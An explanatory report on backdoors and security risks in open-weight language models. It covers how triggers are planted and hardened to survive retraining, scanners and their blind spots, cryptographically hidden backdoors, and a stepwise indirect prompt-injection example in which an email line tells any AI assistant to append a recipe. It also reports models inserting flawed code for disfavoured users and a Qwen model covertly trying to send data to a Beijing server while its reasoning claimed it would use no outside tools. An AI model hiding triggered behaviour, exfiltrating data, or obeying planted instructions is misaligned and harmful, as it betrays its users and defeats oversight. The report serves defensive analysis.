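The trigger did almost nothing to the original model, so the effect must come from the altered weights. On 100 harmless factual questions, an altered model got 84 right and the original got 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This backdoor would be of little use against someone who self-hosts a model privately, since that person could remove the refusals anyway. It would matter more to a company that runs the model as a public chatbot, because a stranger who knew the trigger could switch off its refusals. The experiment shows that a small change is enough to create this backdoor, but not that such a small change could also be used to steal passwords.

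### Would it work often enough to be useful?

Atkins accepts that a backdoor is possible in theory but thinks making one work in practice would be very hard. El Balad reports three of his reasons: language models' outputs vary, large companies test and retrain models before using them, and people review the code that models write.

The experiments support the first reason only in part. Fogel and colleagues' backdoor failed on about half of the HarmBench requests, but others have worked every time when tested right after planting. Many attackers can also tolerate failures. A hacker who fails to break into a network may set off an alarm, but when a backdoor fails, the model usually just behaves normally. If a backdoor works 7 percent of the time and its trigger appears 32 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.93^32, or about 90 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. Such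 a backdoor is much less useful to an attacker who needs it to work at one particular moment.

Because a model's outputs vary, the backdoor may also go off by accident and expose the attacker. Hu and colleagues found no false triggers on ordinary command-line requests and a rate of at most 0.06 percent on requests made to resemble the triggered ones. At that rate, a million of these similar requests would produce up to 600 unexplained commands, and somebody might notice one. Smaller tests can't rule out rates this low. If a model misbehaves on none of 100 clean inputs, its actual rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 3 percent.

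A careful code reviewer may catch a security flaw that a backdoored model has inserted into a program, although a planted flaw can look exactly like an accidental one. Review does much less when the model is an agent, because an agent runs commands while it works and could send credentials to an attacker before anyone reviews the finished code. Limiting which servers the agent can contact would help more, even if nobody knows that the model has a backdoor.

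### Does retraining remove it?

Retraining is the strongest of Atkins's three reasons. The same weights serve many purposes, so when a company changes them for a new task, it can disturb the backdoor by accident. This can happen even if the company trains only on clean examples, which never contain the trigger and so don't directly teach the model to stop responding to it.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made the question well known. Its researchers gave models backdoors, including one that made them insert security flaws into code, then put them through safety training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the code backdoors stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Some backdoors also survived adversarial training, in which developers provoke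 bad behaviour and train the model out of it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour. However, safety training is not designed to remove an unknown backdoor, and a company that retrains a model for its own work changes it in other ways.

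Zhan and colleagues studied that more ordinary case. They gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor that responded to a comment in a program by uploading a file of credentials. All three did so every time when the trigger was present. The researchers then acted as an unsuspecting company. They fine-tuned the models on clean examples of software repair and followed this with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for fixing problems. They also tested a hardened version of the backdoor, which the attacker had trained further before release so that it would survive. The figures are attack success rates from a single try:

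| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Atkins is right that retraining helps, since fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect. But some of the effect remained, and reinforcement learning removed almost nothing more. The hardening worked even though the attacker had never seen the company's training data. The attacker did know what kind of work the model would do and which harness it would run in, but the maker of a popular coding model could guess both fairly well.

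In the same experiments, the ordinary backdoor cut the 30-billion-weight model's success rate on a set of real software problems from 33.7 percent to 6.7 percent. That is a problem for the attacker, because no company would choose a coding model that had become so much worse. The models that Hu and colleagues poisoned lost no measurable ability, so this damage is avoidable, but avoiding it can take some skill.

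Hu and colleagues reported 92.7 percent after post-training, while Zhan and colleagues found 7 to 20 percent for ordinary backdoors, but much of the difference may come from how they counted. Hu and colleagues allowed 32 tries, so a model that produced the command only 8 percent of the time would score about 93 percent. The rate per try may be higher than that 8 percent, but both results are consistent with backdoors that survive in a weakened form.

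Larger models may keep backdoors better. Backdoor success rose with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and Souly and colleagues cite the same pattern from *Sleeper Agents*. However, Zhan and colleagues' largest model kept less of its ordinary backdoor than their mid-sized model did. These models are all much smaller than Kimi K3, so it is hard to say how well a backdoor would last in it.

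Whether a backdoor survives safety retraining can also depend on the length of its trigger. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on two older models in which backdoors with short triggers were nearly useless after one round of retraining, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds.

Besides training the model on its usual work, a company that suspects a backdoor can try planting a second, known backdoor and then training that one away, in the hope that the unknown one goes with it. Huang and colleagues tested this in 115 experiments on an eight-billion-weight Qwen model. Planting the known backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original ones, and training it away removed nearly all the rest. When an attacker had planted several backdoors at once, planting the known one erased only about 36 percent. The original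 backdoors weren't specially hardened, so the method might do worse against a maker that expected it.

Many companies do not retrain the models they download, so any backdoor keeps its full strength. Others retrain them heavily. Zhan and colleagues report that Anysphere made Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 through more pretraining, a short period of fine-tuning and then a great deal of reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that the reinforcement learning would have done little to remove a backdoor if K2.5 had contained one. The extra pretraining might have done more. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but the speed varied with how they had planted it.

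## Could testers find a backdoor, and has one been found?

Testers can find some kinds of backdoor, but no test can prove that a model has none. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that the maker of a major open-weight model planted a backdoor in it. Researchers have seen Chinese models behave in ways that a backdoor might explain, but innocent explanations fit those cases at least as well.

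### Why good behaviour in tests is not proof

The simplest test is to send the model many prompts and watch for misbehaviour. Suppose a randomly chosen prompt contains the trigger with probability p. One test then misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability:

(1 − p)^n

If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the trigger, a million tests will still miss it about 37 percent of the time. Reducing that to 5 percent takes about three million tests.

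A large company could run three million tests, but one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance that a random test hits the trigger. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. Even with 32,000, a random five-token string would match a particular five-token trigger only about once in 3 × 10^22 attempts, far more than anyone could run.

Testers can improve their odds by guessing which trigger an attacker would choose. A defence contractor that fears a backdoor aimed at it can test the model on its own projects, with its own file names and tools. If the trigger is the company's name, almost all of those tests will contain it.

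Some triggers are harder to guess. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists several that depend on the software around the model, such as the name of a connected tool, a particular set of permissions, or details that build up over several turns of a conversation. Someone who tests the model only in a chat window won't produce the first two, so a clean result there doesn't show that the same model is safe inside an agent.

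The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour. Since a planted security flaw can look like an accident, the tester has to compare how often the model writes flawed code with and without the suspected trigger. Reliably detecting a rise from 19 to 27 percent, for example, takes more than 400 programs with the trigger and as many without it, just to test a single candidate trigger.

### Microsoft's search for triggers

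Microsoft researchers have found a way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
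2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

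The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on four families of models with the fixed-sentence backdoor:

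| Scanner | What it has to assume | Detection rate, by model family |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's | The model memorised its poisoned examples | 67–100% |
| BAIT | The backdoor always produces the same output | 43–92% on three families; unfinished after 24 hours on the fourth |
| ICLScan | The tester already knows the hidden behaviour | 0–67% |

Both rivals did worse here than in their inventors' own papers. Microsoft's scanner might also do worse when somebody else tests it.

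Triggers are often imprecise, so a tester may not need the exact string to set off a backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

The researchers tested fixed strings as triggers, in models with at most 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The last step also depends on knowing roughly what harm to look for. The researchers used one score to find backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce insecure code, and they would need a new score to find one that steals passwords. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

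Microsoft's method may miss a trigger based on meaning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. When they tried Microsoft's method on it, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

### Reading the model's internal activity

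As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A tester can train a small program, called a probe, to detect from these numbers whether a backdoor is active. Matsuoka reports that probes have scored above 99 percent on models with deliberately planted backdoors. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one. A probe that scores 99 percent can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare, because there are so many more clean prompts.

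To train a probe, a tester usually needs examples of the bad behaviour. Detecting a backdoor is much easier when the trigger is known, as *LLM Forensics* (2026) illustrates. The paper studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Patterns in the activations separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, turning off the patterns that best detected the trigger rarely stopped the model from changing language. Other patterns controlled the language change, so a tester who has found where a model detects a trigger may still have to look elsewhere to disable the backdoor.

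Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the tester knows what the backdoor does, such as inserting a flaw, and wants to find its trigger. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the bad behaviour, then tried to work out what those changes meant. This method recovered the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing the model with another one

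If a model's original maker is suspected of planting a backdoor, testers may have no clean copy to compare the model with. Haselhorst and colleagues create a reference by taking a different public model, which they assume is clean, and training it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not any hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the models differ. Groups related to the trigger should rank near the top, where a person can read them.

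They tested eight models with planted backdoors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 (using the one of two difference measures that gave better separation), while random rankings scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The method was weaker on triggers that combined two conditions. In one model, the backdoor activated only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. That model's triggered prompts stood out much less from near misses than the Harry Potter ones did.

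The method produces a ranking, and someone has to read the top groups and decide whether anything is wrong, so it has no false alarm rate in the usual sense. It also needs test prompts that come close to the trigger. The researchers had an AI model write most of the prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they themselves specified a few groups related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would include such prompts, but a real tester would have to rely on that being true.

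Methods of this kind have already found censorship in Chinese models. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined Alibaba's Qwen2.5, politically sensitive prompts ranked higher than chance, scoring 0.30 and 0.54 on their two measures, compared with 0.16 for a random ranking. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an internal feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government.

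Censorship resembles a backdoor in that it is trained into the weights and appears only on certain subjects. CAISI confirmed this by running the models on its own machines, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In Chinese, DeepSeek's R1-0528 repeated Communist Party talking points at a rate of 25.7 percent, compared with 1.4 to 3.6 percent for American models. But Chinese law openly requires developers to follow the party line, and testers already knew to ask about Tiananmen Square, whereas they have no such list of subjects when looking for a secret trigger.

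### Backdoors that mathematics can hide

Better scanners may never find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds it accurate, but the company can get any application approved with tiny changes, such as different last digits in the amount requested.

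Their first method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the model, and the changes to the loan application serve as the signature. Setting off the backdoor without the key would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is practically impossible. A tester who can only send inputs will therefore never find one on which the clean and backdoored models differ, but someone who can read the weights might notice the added check. The method works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

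The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed training procedure exactly but secretly chooses the starting numbers that are supposed to be random. Telling these numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving a math problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this second result for two simple kinds of classifier, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The proof does not cover today's language models, which have many layers and go through several stages of training. It also does not show that the backdoors people actually plant are this well hidden, and Microsoft's results show that many are not. But it does rule out a scanner guaranteed to work on every model, since scanners can fail even on some very simple models.

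Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on attackers who can only supply training examples, some marked as triggered and some not. The model has to learn from these examples what counts as a trigger, so a defender with as many marked examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

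Kaneko's result helps testers less than it might seem, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which a tester usually lacks. The result also doesn't apply to someone who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or controls the randomness of training. A model's maker can do both, so the result limits outsiders who poison data much more than it limits the developers who worry American officials.

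### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a backdoor, and a scanner that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the scanner catches 88 percent of backdoors, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent. If it catches 20 percent of the kind that a skilled maker would plant, the chance falls only to about 4 percent. The 5 and 20 percent figures are invented for illustration. Microsoft measured the 88 percent rate on backdoors it mostly planted itself, so that rate may not apply to backdoors planted by a careful foreign intelligence service.

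Matsuoka recommends controls outside the model, such as a separate program that decides which actions an agent may take, and backups that the agent cannot alter. These controls work equally well whether or not a scanner can detect the backdoor.

### Are open weights easier to inspect?

Open weights make it easier for outsiders to look for a backdoor. Every method described above except sending prompts requires access to the model's internals. Microsoft says its scanner can't check proprietary models that people reach only through an online service. An independent researcher can therefore examine DeepSeek V4 Pro far more thoroughly than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

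A downloaded file also stays the same, so other people can repeat a test and check the result. Remler points out that users of Chinese online services have no technical way to verify that the model they are using is the one advertised. The same is true of American services, where the provider could change the model after a test.

The developer of a closed model can still inspect more than outsiders can, because it has the training data and records as well as the weights. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic have to trust the company to inspect its own model, but they can at least sue an American company that deceives them. With a Chinese open-weight model, only the developer has the training records, and the developer is the party under suspicion.

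### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence about insecure code from a Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike, which later traced the South Korean bank attacks. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of the full DeepSeek-R1 model. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

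The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for. These included a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan and organisations run by Uyghurs or by Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks. The researchers sent each combination five times, making 30,250 prompts. Another language model then rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human reviewer 91 percent of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

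When the prompt didn't say what the code was for, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. CrowdStrike's headline claim that the likelihood increased by "up to 50%" refers to the relative increase (about 43 percent when calculated from these two figures), not to the share of code that was vulnerable.

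The result for each description is based on 250 answers, so the 27.2 percent figure has a margin of error of at least five percentage points. CrowdStrike says that several of the 121 descriptions had statistically significant effects. Unless the analysis corrected for the number of tests, about six would be significant at the usual threshold by chance alone. However, the effect is probably real, because chance results would not tend to cluster around subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers showed the same pattern, often more strongly.

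R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost never did. It sometimes wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. In a separate exercise, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur group. Every version had severe flaws, and one left its administration page open to anyone. Versions of a football fan site also had flaws, but much milder ones.

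CrowdStrike does not know the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways.

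This would be a poor backdoor. In the Tibet example, its attack success rate would be 27.2 percent and its false trigger rate 19 percent, so the trigger would make only a modest difference. The refusals would also drive away some of the people an attacker wanted to reach. The behaviour looks much more like a side effect than a deliberate backdoor, although a motive is easy to imagine, since Chinese intelligence has an interest in Tibetan and Uyghur groups.

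### Do newer models do the same?

Nobody appears to have repeated CrowdStrike's full experiment on 2026 models. The closest is a May 2026 test by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does much of its work for the US government. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that the firm ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the prompts made the user appear to work for a particular country's government or defence industry, instead of mentioning sensitive subjects.

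In one test, the models built an administration tool either for an ordinary user or for a US government agency:

| Model | Security flaws when the user was a US agency | Refusals on subjects sensitive in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | About 130% more | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Smaller increase | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Smaller increase | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No increase reported; lowest overall flaw score of the five | 32% |
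| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fewer | 2% |

Kimi K2.5's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese models in general sabotage American code. The Qwen result is large enough to justify a follow-up study. A model might make more mistakes when writing for a government agency because it writes a longer and more complicated program. Researchers could check this by comparing flaws per line. Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment and says they do not show backdoors or deliberate insertion of flaws.

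Cohere's finding about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next looks more like spying, because the model tried to send a test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. It had been writing a rule to catch malicious downloads, and it wrote in its reasoning that it would use no outside tools. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. At exactly one in 100,000, a tester who watched 10,000 actions would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no attempts, and a service that handles ten million actions a week would have about 100 attempts in that time.

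Outside researchers think Alibaba probably trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud servers, so the model learned to do the same. The Indian Express reports another criticism, that Cohere steered the model by giving it the start of a network command and letting it fill in the address. Cohere says the original attempt happened without such help, and it has published its records so others can check. Cohere could not establish whether the behaviour was deliberate. Cohere competes with Alibaba, but its co-founder Ivan Zhang said Cohere had seen strange behaviour in its own models too.

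### What is possible, what officials suspect, and what anyone has found

Public statements about Chinese models often run together three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A developer could hide a backdoor in open weights | Researchers have planted them in Qwen and other models | Shown |
| Chinese developers may have done so, or may do so if Beijing asks | Chinese law, past cases involving other technology, and odd behaviour with innocent explanations | Suspected |
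| A developer planted a backdoor in a major model it released | None in public | Not found |

McGuire's remark that the potential for sleeper agents exists belongs in the first row. DHS's warning that DeepSeek's models "may contain" malware belongs in the second, as does most of Remler's argument. Remler, who used to work on AI policy at the State Department, argues that Chinese companies have no legal basis to refuse a request from the intelligence services. Since 2021, they have also had to report security flaws to the government before making them public. Remler cites evidence of backdoors in Huawei's telecoms equipment as a preview of what could happen with AI. These are good reasons to be suspicious of the developers, but they are evidence of motive and opportunity, not of a backdoor in any particular model.

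Reports of "malicious models" can also be mistaken for proof of the third claim. Matsuoka cites a security company that found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Those files contained ordinary malicious code rather than a backdoor learned in training, and at least one was set to run its code as soon as someone loaded it. ProjectDiscovery's backdoored Qwen model shows that the attack works, but not that Alibaba has used it.

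In July 2026, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that no solid evidence had ever confirmed the fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models. The tests published since then, including Cohere's, have not changed that. US agencies may have classified evidence, but the officials who have spoken publicly have described the danger of backdoors without saying that anyone has found one.

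## What other security weaknesses do users of open-weight models take on?

A company that runs an open-weight model takes on security work that the provider of a closed model would otherwise do, such as checking the model file, filtering prompts and answers, and watching for attacks. The model may also be easier for outsiders to hijack, but that seems to depend more on how the developer trained it than on whether the weights are public. The best-known worry about DeepSeek, that users' data ends up in China, applies to its app and online service, not to a copy that a company runs itself.

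### How a stranger hijacks an agent

Suppose an office worker has an agent that can read and send email, and a prankster wants to make it do something silly.

1. The prankster sends the worker an ordinary-looking message. At the bottom is a line asking any AI assistant that reads it to end its summary with a pancake recipe.
2. The worker asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail.
3. The harness fetches the messages and puts their text into the model's prompt, along with the worker's request.
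4. The model processes all of this as one long series of tokens. If it treats the prankster's line as part of its job, the summary ends with a pancake recipe.

A thief who used the same method to steal files would be hard to spot, because the agent would send the files from the worker's own account. Security specialists also call this method indirect prompt injection.

Albergotti (2025) described an attack much like this one in *DeepSeek’s hidden security risks foreshadow AI’s future* and said such attacks were not yet a real-world problem. Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at the security company SentinelOne, told him that the danger from DeepSeek's weights was mostly theoretical but would grow once companies let models control computers, as many now do.

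In ordinary software, a programmer can make a database treat whatever a customer types into the "name" box as only a name, even if it looks like a command. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to do this with a language model. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions in emails and web pages, and the harness can label such text, but the model may still follow those instructions. A policy draft on the website Educated Guesswork (2026) says nobody yet knows how to eliminate this risk entirely in AI models, including closed ones.

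Companies can prevent this kind of data theft, whichever model they use. It requires an agent that reads text from strangers, has access to something secret, and can send data out, so removing any one of the three stops it. But doing so can make an agent much less useful. An email assistant, for example, needs to read strangers' messages and send replies.

### DeepSeek in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026

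CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Its most quoted result, which Remler repeats, is that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. This ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked. Rates of 60 and 5 percent would give the same ratio as rates of 1.2 and 0.1 percent, but would worry a company much more. The result also concerns one developer's models, not open-weight models in general.

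In July 2026, CAISI reported much better results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The testers built a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and gave each model tools for working with them. They planted attacks in this material and recorded whether the model carried out the attacker's task.

In one test, CAISI used 31 attacks that anyone can find online. It tried four malicious tasks in each of three hiding places (an email, a calendar event and a document), for 12 combinations. For each model and combination, it found the attack that worked best on practice scenarios and measured how well that attack did on new ones. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

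In a harder test, an automated system kept generating new attacks tailored to the model and tried them one at a time. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, so it is weak evidence for an exact ranking. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

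The harder test better shows what a determined attacker could do, because published attacks are the easiest for a developer to train against. An attacker can also run a similar search in private. Someone who wants to hijack a company's GLM-5.2 agent can download the same weights, try thousands of emails, and send only the one that works, though they still have to guess which harness the company uses and what instructions it gives the model. With a closed model, the provider might notice those attempts.

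CAISI tested the American models with all the filters their public versions have, and the open-weight models with no added filters. That is the right comparison for a company choosing between buying Claude and running GLM-5.2 as downloaded. It may exaggerate the difference between the models themselves, because some of the American advantage could come from filters, which a company that hosts its own model can also install.

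The 2025 and 2026 tests used different models and possibly different attacks, so comparing them doesn't measure how much Chinese models have improved. But GLM-5.2's weights are as public as DeepSeek's, and it was harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested alongside it. This suggests that the developer's training matters a lot.

Experiments suggest that extra training can make open-weight models harder to hijack. AI21, an AI developer, trained NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL further in practice environments from Alice, and the model's resistance to hijacking rose by 41 points, according to Business News This Week's *Alice Collaborates with Inflection AI and AI21*. In Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), another Nemotron model ignored 47 percent of planted instructions before extra training and 93 percent afterwards. Those instructions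 were meant to waste tokens, which runs up the user's bill or ties up their hardware. Alice and Scale AI both sell this kind of help, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, a company that holds the weights can do this training itself, while customers of a closed model mostly have to wait for the provider to do it.

### Dangers in the file

A model file can do harm as soon as it is loaded. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can contain program code as well as weights. Loading such a file can run that code with whatever access the user's programs have. Attackers already do this, and researchers at the security company F5 Labs warn against treating a download site's scans as a guarantee, Help Net Security reports. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the weights and their labels, which removes this particular danger.

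Models often also come with ordinary program code, such as scripts for running them or a recommended harness. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint warns in IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?* that attackers can slip malicious code into the repositories where people publish models. He thinks companies rushing to adopt AI aren't fully inspecting what they download. This is an old problem with free software, and the usual precautions apply, such as testing the download on an isolated machine first.

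Users may also encounter altered copies of a model, most of which have an innocent purpose. People fine-tune a model for a particular job, merge it with another model, or compress it by storing each weight less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. CAISI itself ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, with one byte per weight instead of two, because Z.ai seems to run that version for its own customers. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks to check that nothing had gone wrong.

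Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance. Benchmark scores that measure ability are therefore a poor guide to safety. A company could download someone else's compressed copy of a model, find that it works as well as the original, and not realise that it is easier to hijack.

After a model has been altered several times, its users may not know what it is made of. Albergotti noticed in early 2025 that open models were becoming mixtures, distilled from one source and built on another, and thought it might soon be hard to tell which country a model came from. This matters for security even if nobody has acted in bad faith. If researchers find a serious weakness in a Kimi model, companies using a renamed derivative won't know that the warning applies to them. IT之家's *助力 AI 管控* reports that Cisco has contributed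 tools for tracing a model's origin to Model Risk Bench, a suite of risk tests that NVIDIA launched in December 2026.

### What a signature proves

The signature check that Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend works as follows:

1. The developer runs the finished file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint.
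2. The developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key and publishes the signature.
3. The user calculates the fingerprint of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature, using a public key that the developer has published.

A fingerprint without a signature is weaker protection, because an intruder who breaks into the download page can replace both the file and the fingerprint, but would need the secret key to forge a signature. According to NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity*, the company signs every model in NIM, its line of ready-to-run AI packages, so customers can detect unauthorised changes before using a model.

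A valid signature answers fewer questions than people might hope:

| Question | Does a valid signature settle it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the file since its maker signed it? | Yes |
| Did the developer sign it? | Only if the public key really is the developer's and nobody has stolen the secret one |
| Is the model safe? | No |
| Is a compressed or retrained copy trustworthy? | No, because the original signature no longer matches |

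Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a standard that keeps a model's weights encrypted until a computer proves that it meets the developer's conditions. But if an attacker has extracted a key from the hardware, a signature made with that key looks as valid as the rightful owner's.

The check in the last row is the most awkward in practice. Any change to the model breaks the match, so a harmless compressed copy fails just as a sabotaged one does. Whoever made the compressed copy can sign it, but then the user has to trust that person as well as the original developer.

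When a model file has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording its integrity as an open risk. They argue that no amount of testing can confirm a file's identity, because tests only show how it behaves. This is right, but a company has to test the model as well as check the signature, because a genuine file can still contain a badly trained model.

### The work that moves to the user

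Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint paper on October 16. Its title is *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, and it sorts 30 types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. Because open-weight models often arrive as bare files, a company that self-hosts has to supply several things:

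- Filters that check what goes into the model and what comes out.
- Rules on who may use the model, and limits on how many requests each person can send.
- People who supervise the model's work.
- Someone to follow the news about the model, including newly reported weaknesses, new ways of misusing it, new variants, and changes to the site that distributes it.

Microsoft and NVIDIA suggest relying on several layers of protection that a company can update quickly, because retraining a model and distributing the new version may take too long. Attackers also read reports of new weaknesses. As a stopgap, a company can install a filter that blocks a newly published attack while it waits for a better model.

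Users who self-host also choose the model's settings, and choices that save money can make it much less safe. Scale AI tested Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 500 dangerous prompts, such as disguised requests for help with weapons. Its risk score, where lower is better, was 25.8 when the model reasoned before answering and 56.4 when it did not. Reasoning takes extra tokens, so a company that turns it off to cut costs could more than double this score without knowing it. Extra training lowered the scores to 15.3 with reasoning and 38.1 without, but with reasoning on, it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 8 to 12.5 percent.

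The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that a company running its own open-weight model may lack a legal protection called indemnity, which is a provider's promise to cover the company's losses if the model's output causes legal trouble.

A big bank can probably manage all of this, but a firm with ten employees may not have anyone who could. Such a firm can pay an American cloud company to host the model and do part of the work. Microsoft, for instance, looks for malware and signs of tampering in some of the models it offers, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. The scans cover prominent models, so Microsoft may not have checked an obscure one.

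Microsoft sells hosting for open-weight models, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run them and publishes models of its own, so they are unlikely to tell companies to avoid open weights. Their list of duties is believable partly because it makes their own products look like more work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis now uses their list of risks to compare both open-weight and closed models in a public safety index.

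### Where the data goes

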